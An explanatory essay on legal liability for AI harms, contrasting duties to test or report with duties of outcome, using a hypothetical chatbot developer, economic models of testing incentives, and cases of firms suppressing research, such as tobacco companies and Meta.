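# Duties to investigate and duties of outcome in responsibility for AI harms

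## What is the difference between a duty to investigate and a duty of outcome?

Laws that hold organisations responsible for harm impose two broad kinds of duty. A duty to investigate requires an organisation to test, monitor or inquire, and the organisation breaches it by failing to do so, even if nobody shows any harm. Under a duty of outcome, the breach or the remedy depends on proof that someone suffered harm or unequal treatment. Product safety, medicines and equality law contain versions of both. Legislators now have to choose between them, or combine them, for the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models.

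A hypothetical case illustrates the difference. A company called Halden trains a large AI model and releases it as a chatbot that millions of people use. Late in very long conversations, the model might lose track of medicines the user mentioned earlier and recommend a dangerous combination. A two-week test would show whether this happens, but Halden never runs it.

The fault may not exist, it may exist but not yet have harmed anyone, or it may exist and have put a user, Tomas, in hospital after he took the pills. Halden behaved the same way in all three cases, but its legal position varies a great deal, depending on which of five rules applies.

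The side with the burden of proof must convince the court, and it loses if its evidence is insufficient. Someone suing for compensation must usually show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal prosecutor must meet a much higher standard. Causation is the link a claimant must prove between the defendant's conduct or product and the harm. The ordinary test is whether the harm would have happened anyway. If Tomas had already decided to take those pills together on a friend's advice, the chatbot's answer may have made no difference.

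| Rule | What triggers it | Who proves what | When it applies | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability (for products) | Harm from a defective product | The victim proves the defect, the harm and the link between them | After harm | Compensation |
| Negligence | Harm from a lack of reasonable care | The victim proves the carelessness, the harm and that the carelessness caused it | After harm | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages |
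| Offence of creating risk | Exposing people to a material risk | The prosecutor proves the risk; the defendant proves that it could not reasonably have done more | Once the risk exists | Criminal fine |
| Duty to test | A missing or inadequate test | The regulator proves that the duty covered the company and that the company fell short of it | With or without harm | Fine, or an order to put things right |
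| Duty to report | Silence about a known incident | The regulator proves that the company knew and did not report in time | Once the company knows | Civil penalty |

### Paying for harm: strict liability and negligence

Strict liability makes someone responsible for harm they caused, even without proof that they were careless. The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), imposes strict liability for defective products and expressly counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Tomas would have to prove that the model was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Tomas would not have to prove that Halden should have run the test.

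The directive also eases Tomas's burden of proof. A court must presume a defect if Halden withholds relevant evidence that it has a duty to disclose, or if Tomas shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Once he has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. The court also presumes a defect or causal link if a claimant faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it but shows that it is likely. Halden may rebut any of these presumptions.

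It also has a development risk defence, which succeeds if the company proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. Because this standard is objective, Halden's own ignorance is no defence if a two-week test would have found the fault.

American law is less settled. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that courts impose strict liability on some abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, but rarely add new activities to the list. State courts also have not settled whether software is a "product". *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes negligence as the only form of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers today.

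Negligence is responsibility for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, so the case would focus on the test Halden did not run. Tomas would argue that a careful company would have run it. It would help him if other developers routinely do, since courts generally treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness. He would also have to prove that the lack of testing, and not just the model, caused his injury. This means showing that Halden would have found the fault by testing and would then have fixed it, added a safeguard or held the model back. Strict liability would not require him to prove this.

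This can be hard even when each step looks probable on its own. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the test would have exposed the fault, and a 70% chance that Halden would then have done enough to protect Tomas. The chance that testing would have saved him is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, which is just short of "more likely than not". Judges and juries do not usually do this calculation, but they do have to decide whether testing would probably have saved him.

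Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar whose work Ramakrishnan disputes, argues that AI models are so opaque that victims will struggle to connect a missing test with an injury. Weil sees this as a reason to prefer strict liability for AI developers. Ramakrishnan answers that courts have often relaxed the proof of causation when the ordinary rule would defeat a whole class of deserving claimants. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), an American appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962) is closer to a failure to investigate. A ship's captain made no attempt to rescue a crewman who had gone overboard and had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. Nobody could show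 that a search would have saved him, but the court still ordered the defendant to pay full damages.

These cases put Tomas in a better position than the arithmetic suggests. But they concern a drug overdose and a man lost at sea, and it is still uncertain how generous judges will be about a skipped AI evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do).

Negligence therefore has features of both duties. The court examines conduct, including whether the company looked for faults, much as a regulator enforcing a duty to investigate would. But it awards compensation only if harm followed, so negligence counts as a duty of outcome. If the fault does not exist, or has not yet hurt anyone, Halden owes nothing, even though it was just as careless.

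If Halden had run a sensible test and missed the fault, it could escape a negligence claim through what Justia's *Liability Rules in Principle* calls the "safe harbor" of due care. Under strict liability, though, careful testing would not by itself excuse Halden.

### Punishing the risk itself

Under British workplace safety law, an employer can be liable even if no one is harmed, but the law does not require any particular safety test. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its business does not expose people it does not employ to risks to their health or safety. Under section 40, the accused must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

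In *R v EGS Ltd* (2009), the Court of Appeal set out how little the prosecutor has to show first. A nine-year-old boy leaned through a gap beside an electric gate and pressed the exit button, and the opening gate crushed him. The director of the firm that had installed the electrical components had seen the gap but not recognised it as a hazard. The trial judge threw out the charge, partly because he thought the risk was not foreseeable and that nothing connected the firm's conduct with the accident.

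The appeal judges held that the prosecution had to prove neither point. It had to prove that the firm exposed people to a material risk, meaning one that was more than trivial or fanciful. They said that a risk is a present potential danger, whether or not anyone appreciates it. Causation "is not an essential ingredient of the offence".

Unlike the EGS case, in which a child had died, *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993) involved no illness. Inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in the museum's cooling towers, and the museum argued that no one had established an actual risk to the public. The court read "risk" as the possibility of danger. According to XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger*, the court reasoned that requiring actual danger would have meant the "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the Act.

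An injury still makes a breach easier to prove. In *R v Chargot Ltd* (2008), a House of Lords decision that the Court of Appeal followed, Lord Hope said that when a worker is injured, the facts are themselves evidence of a breach. Where there is no injury, the prosecution must identify the particular risk and prove how the employer breached its duty.

Suppose section 3 covered Halden's chatbot. If the fault exists, a prosecutor could run the test that Halden skipped and show a jury the results, whether or not Tomas was injured. Halden would then have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, which would be hard because the test would have taken only two weeks.

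If the fault does not exist, the prosecution probably fails. In *R v Porter* (2008), the Court of Appeal set aside the conviction of a headmaster whose pupil had fallen on a step in the playground. According to the summary in Estates Gazette, the prosecution had to prove a real risk as opposed to a fanciful or hypothetical one. The museum's towers did contain bacteria, but when nobody has tested a model, the prosecutor can show only that it might be dangerous. The offence therefore reaches further than negligence, because no one need suffer injury, but it still requires a real danger.

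### Looking and telling

A duty to test applies to Halden even if its model is sound. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* imposes such a duty on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. They must evaluate the model using protocols that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave). The Act's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent infringements. "Negligent" describes how the company came to break the rule, and the company can be fined even if no one was injured.

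Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose those fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In a case against Halden, it would have to show that the Act covered the model and that the company had not tested as required, but it would not have to find the dangerous drug advice. English judges reached a similar result under equality law in the 2020 Bridges case, about a police force that had not checked its facial recognition software for bias. Under the Act, a provider that follows neither an approved code of practice nor a European harmonised standard must itself show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

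A duty of this kind covers only what its wording covers. Article 55 concerns systemic risks, which are tied to a model's high-impact capabilities and have large effects on the EU market. Negative effects on public health can qualify, but Halden could argue that a memory failure involving medicines is an ordinary product fault. If Halden were fined, the money would not go toward Tomas's hospital bill.

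A duty to report resembles a duty to investigate but works quite differently. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). The statutory text, as published by Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. The Attorney General enforces the law's civil penalty, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill.

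The reporting deadline runs from the date of discovery. Suppose the fault is real and has injured many people gravely enough to count as a critical safety incident. If Halden has run no test and no hospital has contacted it, it has discovered nothing and has nothing to report. It could comply with the reporting rule indefinitely, but under a duty to test before release, it would have been in breach from the first day.

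The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that SB 53 does not require companies to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A reporting rule built around incidents can leave out a hazard the company already knows about if it has not yet hurt anyone.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains both duties. It requires providers to test their models and to track, document and report serious incidents. Under *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should try to identify and prevent risks, then report any serious incident the model causes despite those efforts.

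A duty to report can overlap with a duty to investigate. "Keeping track" of incidents already requires some monitoring. Some laws also use imputed knowledge, which means they treat an organisation as knowing what it would have learned from a reasonable inquiry. A reporting duty then starts to work like a duty to investigate, because failing to inquire no longer excuses failing to report.

### Why AI sharpens the choice

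In the EGS case, anyone at the gate could see the gap, even if they did not see the danger. Halden's fault, by contrast, appears only late in long conversations that mention particular medicines, so someone has to look for it. Until someone does, a safe model and a dangerous one can look the same from outside.

A fault may also stay hidden after it causes harm. Tomas's doctors may record a bad drug interaction without asking where he got the idea. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Ramakrishnan adds that tracing the harm gets harder when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, because people can then use the model on their own machines. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can log what users do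 with it.

Some harm is also spread too thinly for lawsuits. If the fault gave a million people slightly worse advice, few would find it worth suing. Damage to elections or to the quality of public information may not count as a personal injury, which is one reason van der Merwe and colleagues regard regulation as necessary alongside tort law.

The developer is usually best placed to investigate, because it has the model, the training records and the engineers, and it can test before the public has access. Ramakrishnan thinks that society relies heavily on frontier developers to discover the risks of their own systems, and that this is largely unavoidable.

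Scholars disagree about how strongly the opacity of AI supports strict liability. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) explains that strict liability is attractive because it is hard to say in what sense a self-driving car was negligent, or to prove that billions of inscrutable numbers are defective, but it argues against applying strict liability to every kind of AI. Ramakrishnan thinks the worry about negligence is probably overblown, at least for narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Courts already judge car makers on their policies, release decisions and fatality rates, and they decide cases about human error without explaining how the brain works.

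This is a fair answer to the claim that a court must first understand how the model works internally, but it assumes that there are records to examine. For a fault like Halden's, the most useful record would be a test result, and the prospect of a lawsuit can give a company a reason either to run the test or to avoid it.

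## When does liability for harm lead a firm to test, and when does it reward not knowing?

A test is worth paying for only if the result might change what a firm does next. If Halden would release its chatbot unchanged whatever the test found, it would spend the money for nothing. But if a bad result would lead Halden to fix the model and avoid paying for injuries, the test could save far more than it costs. The law affects this calculation by determining what Halden pays if it stays ignorant and what it must do or pay once it knows.

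In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) modelled a firm that does not know whether its activity is dangerous. The firm can pay to find out before choosing how much to spend on precautions. It tries to minimise its expected cost, which is the sum of each possible cost multiplied by its probability, and is indifferent to uncertainty. Shavell compares the firm's choices with those that minimise the total cost to society of testing, precautions and harm.

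*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) extends the model to insured firms and summarises the results. Strict liability leads the firm to the choice that costs society least. Negligence may or may not, depending on whether the court judges the firm by what it knew, what it should have found out, or what a fully informed firm would have done.

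### One hazard under different rules

Suppose there is a 10% chance that Halden's chatbot has the medicine fault. If it does, the fault will cause $100 million in harm. A test costs $1 million and always gives the right answer. A repair costs $20 million and removes the fault completely.

If nobody tests, the expected harm is 0.1 × 100, or 10. Repairing the model without testing it would cost more, at 20. Testing costs 1 and leads to a repair one time in ten, so the average cost of testing and any repair is 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 3. Society therefore saves 7 if Halden tests.

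Under strict liability, Halden faces these figures if every victim sues, wins and collects full compensation. Staying ignorant costs it 10 and testing costs it 3, so it tests. If it finds the fault, it pays 20 for the repair rather than 100 to victims.

A negligence rule that judges a firm by what it actually knew gives the opposite result. The court asks which precautions were reasonable given Halden's knowledge. Without a test, Halden knew only that there was a 10% chance of harm of 100. Spending 20 on the repair to avoid an expected loss of 10 would have been wasteful, so Halden was not negligent in forgoing it and pays nothing. If Halden tests and finds the fault, however, it must make the repair or become liable for the harm. Testing would cost Halden 3 more on average than not testing, so it does not test, and its users bear the expected harm of 10.

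A court can instead judge Halden by what it should have known, and ask first whether a reasonable firm would have run the test. A reasonable firm would have, because spending 1 on the test cuts the other expected costs from 10 to 2. If Halden skips the test, it is negligent and expects to pay 10. Testing and repairing costs 3, so Halden tests under this rule too.

The actual-knowledge rule rewards ignorance only when ignorance lowers the standard of care. Suppose the repair cost 8 instead of 20. A reasonable firm would then make it without testing, since 8 is less than the expected harm of 10. Halden would spend 8 if it didn't test, but only 1.8 if it tested first and repaired only if necessary, so it would test to avoid a needless repair. The rule discourages testing when a precaution is too expensive to take on suspicion alone, and retraining a large model could easily be such a precaution.

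Holding every firm to the standard of a fully informed one can cause the opposite problem, too much testing. Suppose the test costs 5, and the repair still costs 20 but prevents only 60 of the 100 in harm. Testing and repairing now costs society 5 + 0.1 × (20 + 40) = 11, while not testing costs 10 in expected harm. But if Halden tests and repairs, it has met the standard and owes nothing for the remaining harm. It then expects to pay 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 7, against 10 if it stays ignorant and the court makes it pay for everything, so it runs the test even though the test costs society more than it saves.

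That result depends on the court ignoring causation. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) retells Marcel Kahan's example of a stadium owner who builds a nine-foot fence where ten feet would have been proper. The owner should pay only for balls that clear the fence between nine and ten feet, because a proper fence would not have stopped the higher ones. If Halden likewise has to pay only for the 60 that a repair would have prevented, ignorance costs it 6 and testing costs it 7, so it no longer has a reason to test excessively.

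These calculations also assume that Halden knows the odds. Even under perfectly enforced strict liability, the test pays for itself only if Halden thinks the fault is more than 1.25% likely. A firm that puts the chance at 1% expects to pay 1 if it does nothing and 1.2 if it tests, so it doesn't test. If the true chance is 10%, this is a serious mistake that the threat of liability has not corrected.

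Courts often excuse harm that the defendant could not foresee, which could make this problem worse. They reason that the threat of liability cannot deter someone who does not see the danger. Ben-Shahar points out that liability for unlikely harms also gives people a reason to investigate them, and recommends excusing only risks that would have been too expensive to anticipate. On that approach, a fault that a test costing 1 would have exposed counts as foreseeable, which in effect imputes knowledge of it to the firm.

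### When most victims cannot recover

Strict liability led Halden to test in the example because Halden paid for all the harm it caused. Now suppose that victims recover damages only 15% of the time, because most never learn that a chatbot was involved or cannot prove it. Not testing would then cost Halden 0.15 × 10, or 1.5, while testing with repair would still cost 3, so Halden would choose not to test even under strict liability.

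Halden would not repair the fault even if it learned of it for free, because the repair costs 20 and the expected compensation for a known fault is only 15. It would repair a known fault only if victims succeeded more than 20% of the time, and would pay to look for one only if that rate exceeded 30%. Between those figures, Halden would repair a fault it knew about but would not pay to look for one.

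One remedy is to raise damages in the few claims that succeed. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that if an injurer pays only some of the time, courts can restore the full incentive by dividing the harm by the probability of liability. With a 15% chance of liability, damages for a harm of 100 would have to be about 667. Halden would start to test when damages were just over 200, because the test costs much less than the harm it would prevent, but it would take the full 667 to make its costs match society's. Judges would need to know roughly how many victims never recover damages. Under negligence, very high damages can also push firms into excessive precautions if they are unsure what standard the court will apply.

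The rule on proof can also produce a worse result than a 15% success rate. Suppose Halden's fault causes 40% of the hospital admissions for a certain drug interaction, and no one can tell which ones. A court that requires each patient to show a probability above 50% that Halden's fault caused their admission will reject every claim, and Halden will pay nothing. Ben-Shahar reports that legal scholars call these cases "recurring misses", and that they remove the incentive to take care under both strict liability and negligence.

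Proportional liability would close this gap. Halden would pay 40% of every patient's loss, including the losses it did not cause, and its total bill would equal the harm it did. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), an American court similarly divided liability for DES, a drug that several companies had sold, by market share. But one company's safety research can benefit its competitors, and some scholars doubt that a firm will do enough of this research if it pays for only a share of the harm.

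The legal scholars Ariel Porat and Alex Stein proposed a rule that deals more directly with missing evidence. If nobody can establish what caused an injury, liability should fall on the party that created the uncertainty or had the best opportunity to prevent it. This could give Halden a reason to test its model and keep records, since it would no longer gain from missing evidence. A court would still have to decide which uncertainties Halden could have prevented at a reasonable cost.

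### Adding a duty to test

A regulator can change the calculation without waiting for victims to win. Suppose the law requires Halden to test, the expected fine for skipping the test is 2, and victims still succeed only 15% of the time. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, so if the regulator catches one offender in ten, the actual fine must be 20.

What happens next depends on whether victims can use the test results in court. Some laws bar such evidence through a form of privilege. Suppose victims' chance of success rises to 60% when they can use the results and Halden found the fault but did not fix it. The middle three columns show Halden's expected costs.

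| Rule | Do not test | Test, but leave any fault | Test and repair any fault | Total cost to society of Halden's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to test | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 10 |
| Duty to test, results barred from court | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 11 |
| Duty to test, results usable in court | 3.5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

If the law bars the results, any expected fine above 1 makes Halden test. But it leaves the fault in place, because the repair costs 20 and the expected compensation is only 15. The harm is the same as before, and society has also paid for a test, so the total is 11 instead of 10. (The fine does not count as a cost to society, because it only moves money from Halden to the state.)

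If victims can use the results, leaving a known fault unrepaired costs Halden an expected 60, so it makes the repair and the cost to society falls to 3. The exact figure of 60% does not matter much, since any chance above 20% would make the repair worthwhile.

Usable results make the duty harder to enforce. Halden knows that a bad result will force it to spend 20, so an expected fine of 1 is no longer enough to make it test. The expected fine must exceed 1.5. If it is 1.2, Halden would test if the results were barred but not if they were usable. Privilege therefore encourages testing when fines are low, but in this example the testing leads to no repair.

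A legislator who wanted to keep the test results out of court could add a penalty for leaving a known fault unrepaired. The expected penalty would have to exceed 5, the difference between the cost of the repair and the expected compensation. The fine for not testing would still have to exceed 1.5, because a firm that found the fault would again pay to fix it.

### Tests that miss and repairs that fail

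So far we have assumed that the test is always right. Suppose Halden can choose between that test and another that also costs 1 but catches the fault only half the time. Under strict liability with full recovery, Halden's expected cost is 7 with the weaker test and 3 with the accurate one, because Halden must pay for the harm from faults the weaker test misses. Halden therefore prefers the accurate test.

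Under negligence, Halden may prefer the weaker test. If the court accepts either test as reasonable, Halden owes nothing for a fault that the weak test missed. Its expected cost is 2 with the weak test and 3 with the accurate one, because it doesn't pay to repair faults it hasn't found. Choosing the weak test raises society's cost from 3 to 7. A duty to test can also lead Halden to choose the weak test, even when victims can use the results. If the regulator accepts either test and victims of an undetected fault still win only 15% of the time, the weak test costs Halden 2.75 and the accurate test costs it 3.

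A court or regulator therefore has to judge the quality of the test, not just whether one took place. But a court may know that Halden ran an evaluation without knowing how hard its engineers tried to make the model fail. In an earlier working paper, also called *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) makes the general point that negligence cannot control any part of a firm's care that courts cannot observe. Strict liability can, because the firm pays for the harm whatever the court knows about its precautions.

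A firm's incentive to test also depends on how well it can repair the problems it finds. Under strict liability with full recovery, testing in the original example saves Halden money only if the repair prevents more than 30% of the harm. If Halden had no effective repair and would not withdraw the product, the test would waste money. The example leaves out the possibility that a firm might still use a bad result to warn users.

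### Limited assets and insurance

A firm cannot pay more than it has. Suppose victims always win under strict liability, but Halden's assets are only 25. If the fault exists and Halden has not looked for it, Halden loses all 25, and the victims are not compensated for the other 75. The expected cost of not testing is 0.1 × 25, or 2.5. Testing with repair costs 3, so Halden does not test.

Halden tests only if its assets exceed 30. With assets between about 20 and 30, it would repair a fault it already knew about but would not pay to look for one, just as when victims succeeded between 20% and 30% of the time. Testing and repair together cost 3, which is 30% of the expected harm, so Halden will not do both unless it expects to bear at least 30% of the harm itself.

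Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It also limits how much raising damages can help. When victims succeed 15% of the time, higher damages can lead Halden to test only if it has assets of more than 200, because damages beyond its assets do not increase what it stands to lose. Shavell's 2008 survey lists remedies that include minimum asset requirements, safety regulation and criminal liability. A fine for not testing can be far smaller than the harm, so a firm with modest assets may still be able to pay it. With assets of 25, Halden would test and repair if it faced an expected fine of just over 0.5.

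Insurance can weaken the incentive to test even for a company with plenty of money. Suppose Halden has full liability cover and its premium does not depend on whether it tests. Testing and repairing would cost it 3 and save it nothing. If Halden has to pay part of any claim itself, the test becomes worthwhile only when its share of the 100 is more than 30. Shavell notes that this is why insurers who cannot observe a firm's care typically sell only partial cover.

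An insurer that can observe how much care a firm takes may set the premium accordingly, which restores much of the firm's incentive to be careful. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a firm may still refuse to test. The firms in their model are risk-averse, meaning they will pay to avoid uncertainty, and can buy insurance at a price equal to the expected claims.

Suppose the repair costs 85. Testing, and repairing if necessary, costs 1 + 0.1 × 85, or 9.5 on average, slightly less than the expected harm of 10. If Halden doesn't test, it can buy full cover for a certain 10. If it tests, it has a 90% chance of paying 1 and a 10% chance of paying 86. A cautious firm might well prefer the certain 10. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call the danger of landing in the expensive group "classification risk". Without insurance, not testing would be risky too, and they find that an uninsured firm under strict liability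 always gains from free information.

They do not treat every refusal to test as a failure. Under strict liability in their model, victims are fully compensated whether or not the firm tests, so the insured firm's choice is also best for society once the firm's dislike of risk counts as a cost. This conclusion would not hold if most victims recovered nothing. In the original example, where the repair costs 20 and testing saves 7 on average, a firm would also have to be extraordinarily cautious to refuse the test.

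Better insurance contracts could solve the problem. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe a policy that charges every firm the same premium and gives a rebate to those that investigate, discover that they are dangerous and take the extra care. In the original example, an insurer could charge 2, pay to repair any fault Halden finds, and refuse to cover harm from any unrepaired fault. Halden would then pay 3, including the test, whatever the test found, so it would have no reason to fear the result. The insurer would need to be able to check what Halden did and have a reasonable estimate of how common such faults are.

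Insurance weakens the effect of liability to varying degrees in practice. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research on American company directors from outside the firm's management, which found only thirteen cases in 25 years where directors had to pay out of their own pockets. But premiums may rise after a claim, so insured people still have some reason to be careful. United States law also sometimes forbids insurance against punitive damages, in which case Halden would have to pay them itself and their deterrent effect would not be weakened.

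### When a firm must publish what it finds

A disclosure rule can also give a firm a reason not to test its product, even without lawsuits. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm does not have to test, but it must publish the results if it does. Under voluntary disclosure, it can publish good results and withhold bad ones. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) compare the two rules in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*.

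They begin with firms that are not liable for harm, so buyers bear the risk and pay less for a product they think is dangerous. In a new example, each product is equally likely to be harmless or to do expected harm of 4 to each buyer. The firm earns a profit of 25 if buyers think the product is harmless, 16 if they expect harm of 2 (the average), and 9 if they expect harm of 4.

Under mandatory disclosure, buyers know that a silent firm has not tested, so they expect average harm and the firm earns 16. A firm that tests earns 25 or 9, depending on the result. The average is 17, so testing is worth only 1 to the firm.

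Under voluntary disclosure, a firm can disclose a good test result and earn more, or hide a bad one and earn as much as an untested firm. Buyers know that some silent firms are hiding bad results, so they think less of all silent firms, which means a firm loses more by not testing. A silent product therefore earns at most 16, and testing is worth at least half the gap between 25 and 16, or 4.5.

Voluntary disclosure thus leads to more testing, but society does not always gain. In this example, the information is worth 2 to society if products sell for what they cost to make. The table compares two cases. In the first, every firm can test for 1.2. In the second, half of the firms can test for 3 and the rest cannot afford to test. Total welfare per product is the value to buyers minus harm and the cost of testing.

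| Rule | Every firm can test for 1.2 | Half of the firms can test for 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure | Nobody tests; welfare is 24 | Nobody tests; welfare is 24 |
| Voluntary disclosure | Everyone tests; welfare is 24.3 | Half test and hide bad results; welfare is 23 |

With the cheap test, voluntary disclosure does better. Every firm tests, so buyers can tell that a silent firm got a bad result, and all the information comes out. In 1985, the economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite studied the extreme case, in which testing is free. Buyers will not believe a seller who claims not to have tested, so the seller has to test and publish the results. A law that compels disclosure can remove this pressure, because buyers can then believe that a silent seller never tested.

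With the expensive test, mandatory disclosure does better, because voluntary disclosure leads half the firms to spend 3 on information worth at most 2 to society, and buyers never see the bad results. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had already warned that voluntary disclosure can lead to excessive spending on information, and concluded that sellers should have to disclose. In Polinsky and Shavell's later model, either rule can be better, and they could not find a simple way to tell which one will be.

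Harsher penalties for concealment do not necessarily increase disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay damages for hiding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages rise or as detection becomes more likely. A plausible reason is that buyers will pay more when the seller is silent if they expect compensation for hidden bad news. Because the model covers the sale of an asset rather than the release of a dangerous product, it is a reason for caution about concealment penalties but does not predict how AI companies would respond.

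Liability for harm can change the effect of disclosure rules. Under negligence, Polinsky and Shavell assume that firms take the care courts require and so never have to pay, which means that disclosure rules work as they would without liability. Under strict liability, buyers know they will be fully compensated, so they do not care about the risk. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect, and firms still want the information so that they can set a price that covers their future liability.

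This too depends on full compensation and on buyers being unable to protect themselves. If Tomas could avoid the dangerous drug combination by checking with a pharmacist, he would benefit from a warning. Polinsky and Shavell find that a strictly liable firm would then want to publish even bad news, as long as customers who ignore sensible precautions lose their right to compensation. The warning would reduce the harm the firm has to pay for.

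Mandatory disclosure would clearly be better if the government could perfectly control how much firms test, because firms could no longer avoid bad news by not testing. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to do this. They point to an American rule that requires bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but does not require tests with a heavier rider or tests of how long the brake cables last.

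## What is the evidence that organisations avoid finding out?

Shavell's models show when a firm would gain from not knowing about a hazard. It is harder to establish whether real organisations act on that incentive, because a study that nobody ran leaves no results. Most documented cases concern organisations that investigated a hazard and then either stopped or kept the results to themselves.

These behaviours put a company in different legal positions. If Halden never tests its chatbot, it has no results to conceal. If it cancels a test because the early results look bad, it already suspects a fault, and some laws would treat that as wilful blindness (deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one suspects). If it finishes the test and hides the result, it knows about the fault, and ordinary claims for negligence or deception may be enough if someone can obtain the result.

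Organisations also have more ordinary reasons for not investigating. Research costs money, managers may not care about the answer, and staff may not know how to get it. Fear of legal liability is a convincing explanation only where it accounts for something these reasons do not.

### Research that companies stopped or concealed

The strongest finding about motive comes from the tobacco industry. In 1999 the United States government sued the major cigarette makers under an anti-racketeering statute, alleging that they had misled the public about smoking for decades. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the trial judge, Kessler (2006), found that over about fifty years different companies had "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents, including scientific reports. The judge found that they did this to maintain their public positions on smoking and disease,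 protect themselves from health claims in court, and avoid regulation. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*, an appeal court upheld the findings in part, and in 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear appeals from either side.

A judge reached this conclusion after a trial, so it is much stronger evidence than an accusation. But avoiding lawsuits was only one of the three motives, and the finding does not establish how much each one mattered. A company that wanted to keep selling cigarettes had reason to hide unfavourable research even if no smoker could sue. The finding also concerns research that companies ended or hid, so it provides little evidence about studies they never began.

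Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, faces accusations of all three behaviours. The most detailed account is *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025), which contains written answers to US senators from a researcher who had worked at Meta for more than six years. Sattizahn was one of six current and former employees who gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents.

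Sattizahn alleges that Meta's lawyers blocked entire studies because having the data would be "risky" for the company, and let others continue only if researchers collected less incriminating data. After 2021, when the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed internal Facebook research, lawyers edited the results of almost every report Sattizahn published. In one case, Sattizahn says, Meta erased information from an interview with a mother about sexual harm to her child, who was under 13, because the company considered the information "too risky".

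Meta denies that its lawyers approve or reject research projects or edit results. It says privacy law requires it to delete information collected from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. Sattizahn replies that the researchers never interviewed the child or recorded identifying details, and that the mother consented. Meta also says it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. The six whistleblowers did many of those studies, under the restrictions they complain of. The number of studies is therefore weak evidence against their complaint, which is about what the lawyers let researchers ask and report.

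Some of Sattizahn's own evidence suggests a commercial motive. Sattizahn says that Meta did not invest in accurate data about users' ages because it would then have had to remove many accounts, and that a research director said so explicitly. Safety teams were also short of money. Meta could have made both choices even if it had no fear of being sued.

In 2026 juries began to decide cases about harm to young users. In March a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Facebook and Instagram (MediaPost, *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*, 2026). The jurors decided that Meta knew it was damaging young users' mental health, and that it had hidden what it knew about adults sexually exploiting children on its services (CBS News, *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M*, 2026). In August the judge ordered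 Meta to pay a further $567 million, including $420 million for treatment services for young people.

The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In August, a former researcher told a Tennessee jury that Meta had unethically suppressed and interfered with internal research (Yuan, 2026).

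The New Mexico verdict gives companies more reason to avoid research than the Los Angeles verdict does. A company can conceal only what it knows, and one that had never studied the problem would have had less to conceal. The Los Angeles verdict was based on negligence, against which ignorance is a weaker defence if the company should have investigated. Neither verdict establishes that Meta's lawyers blocked research to keep the company ignorant.

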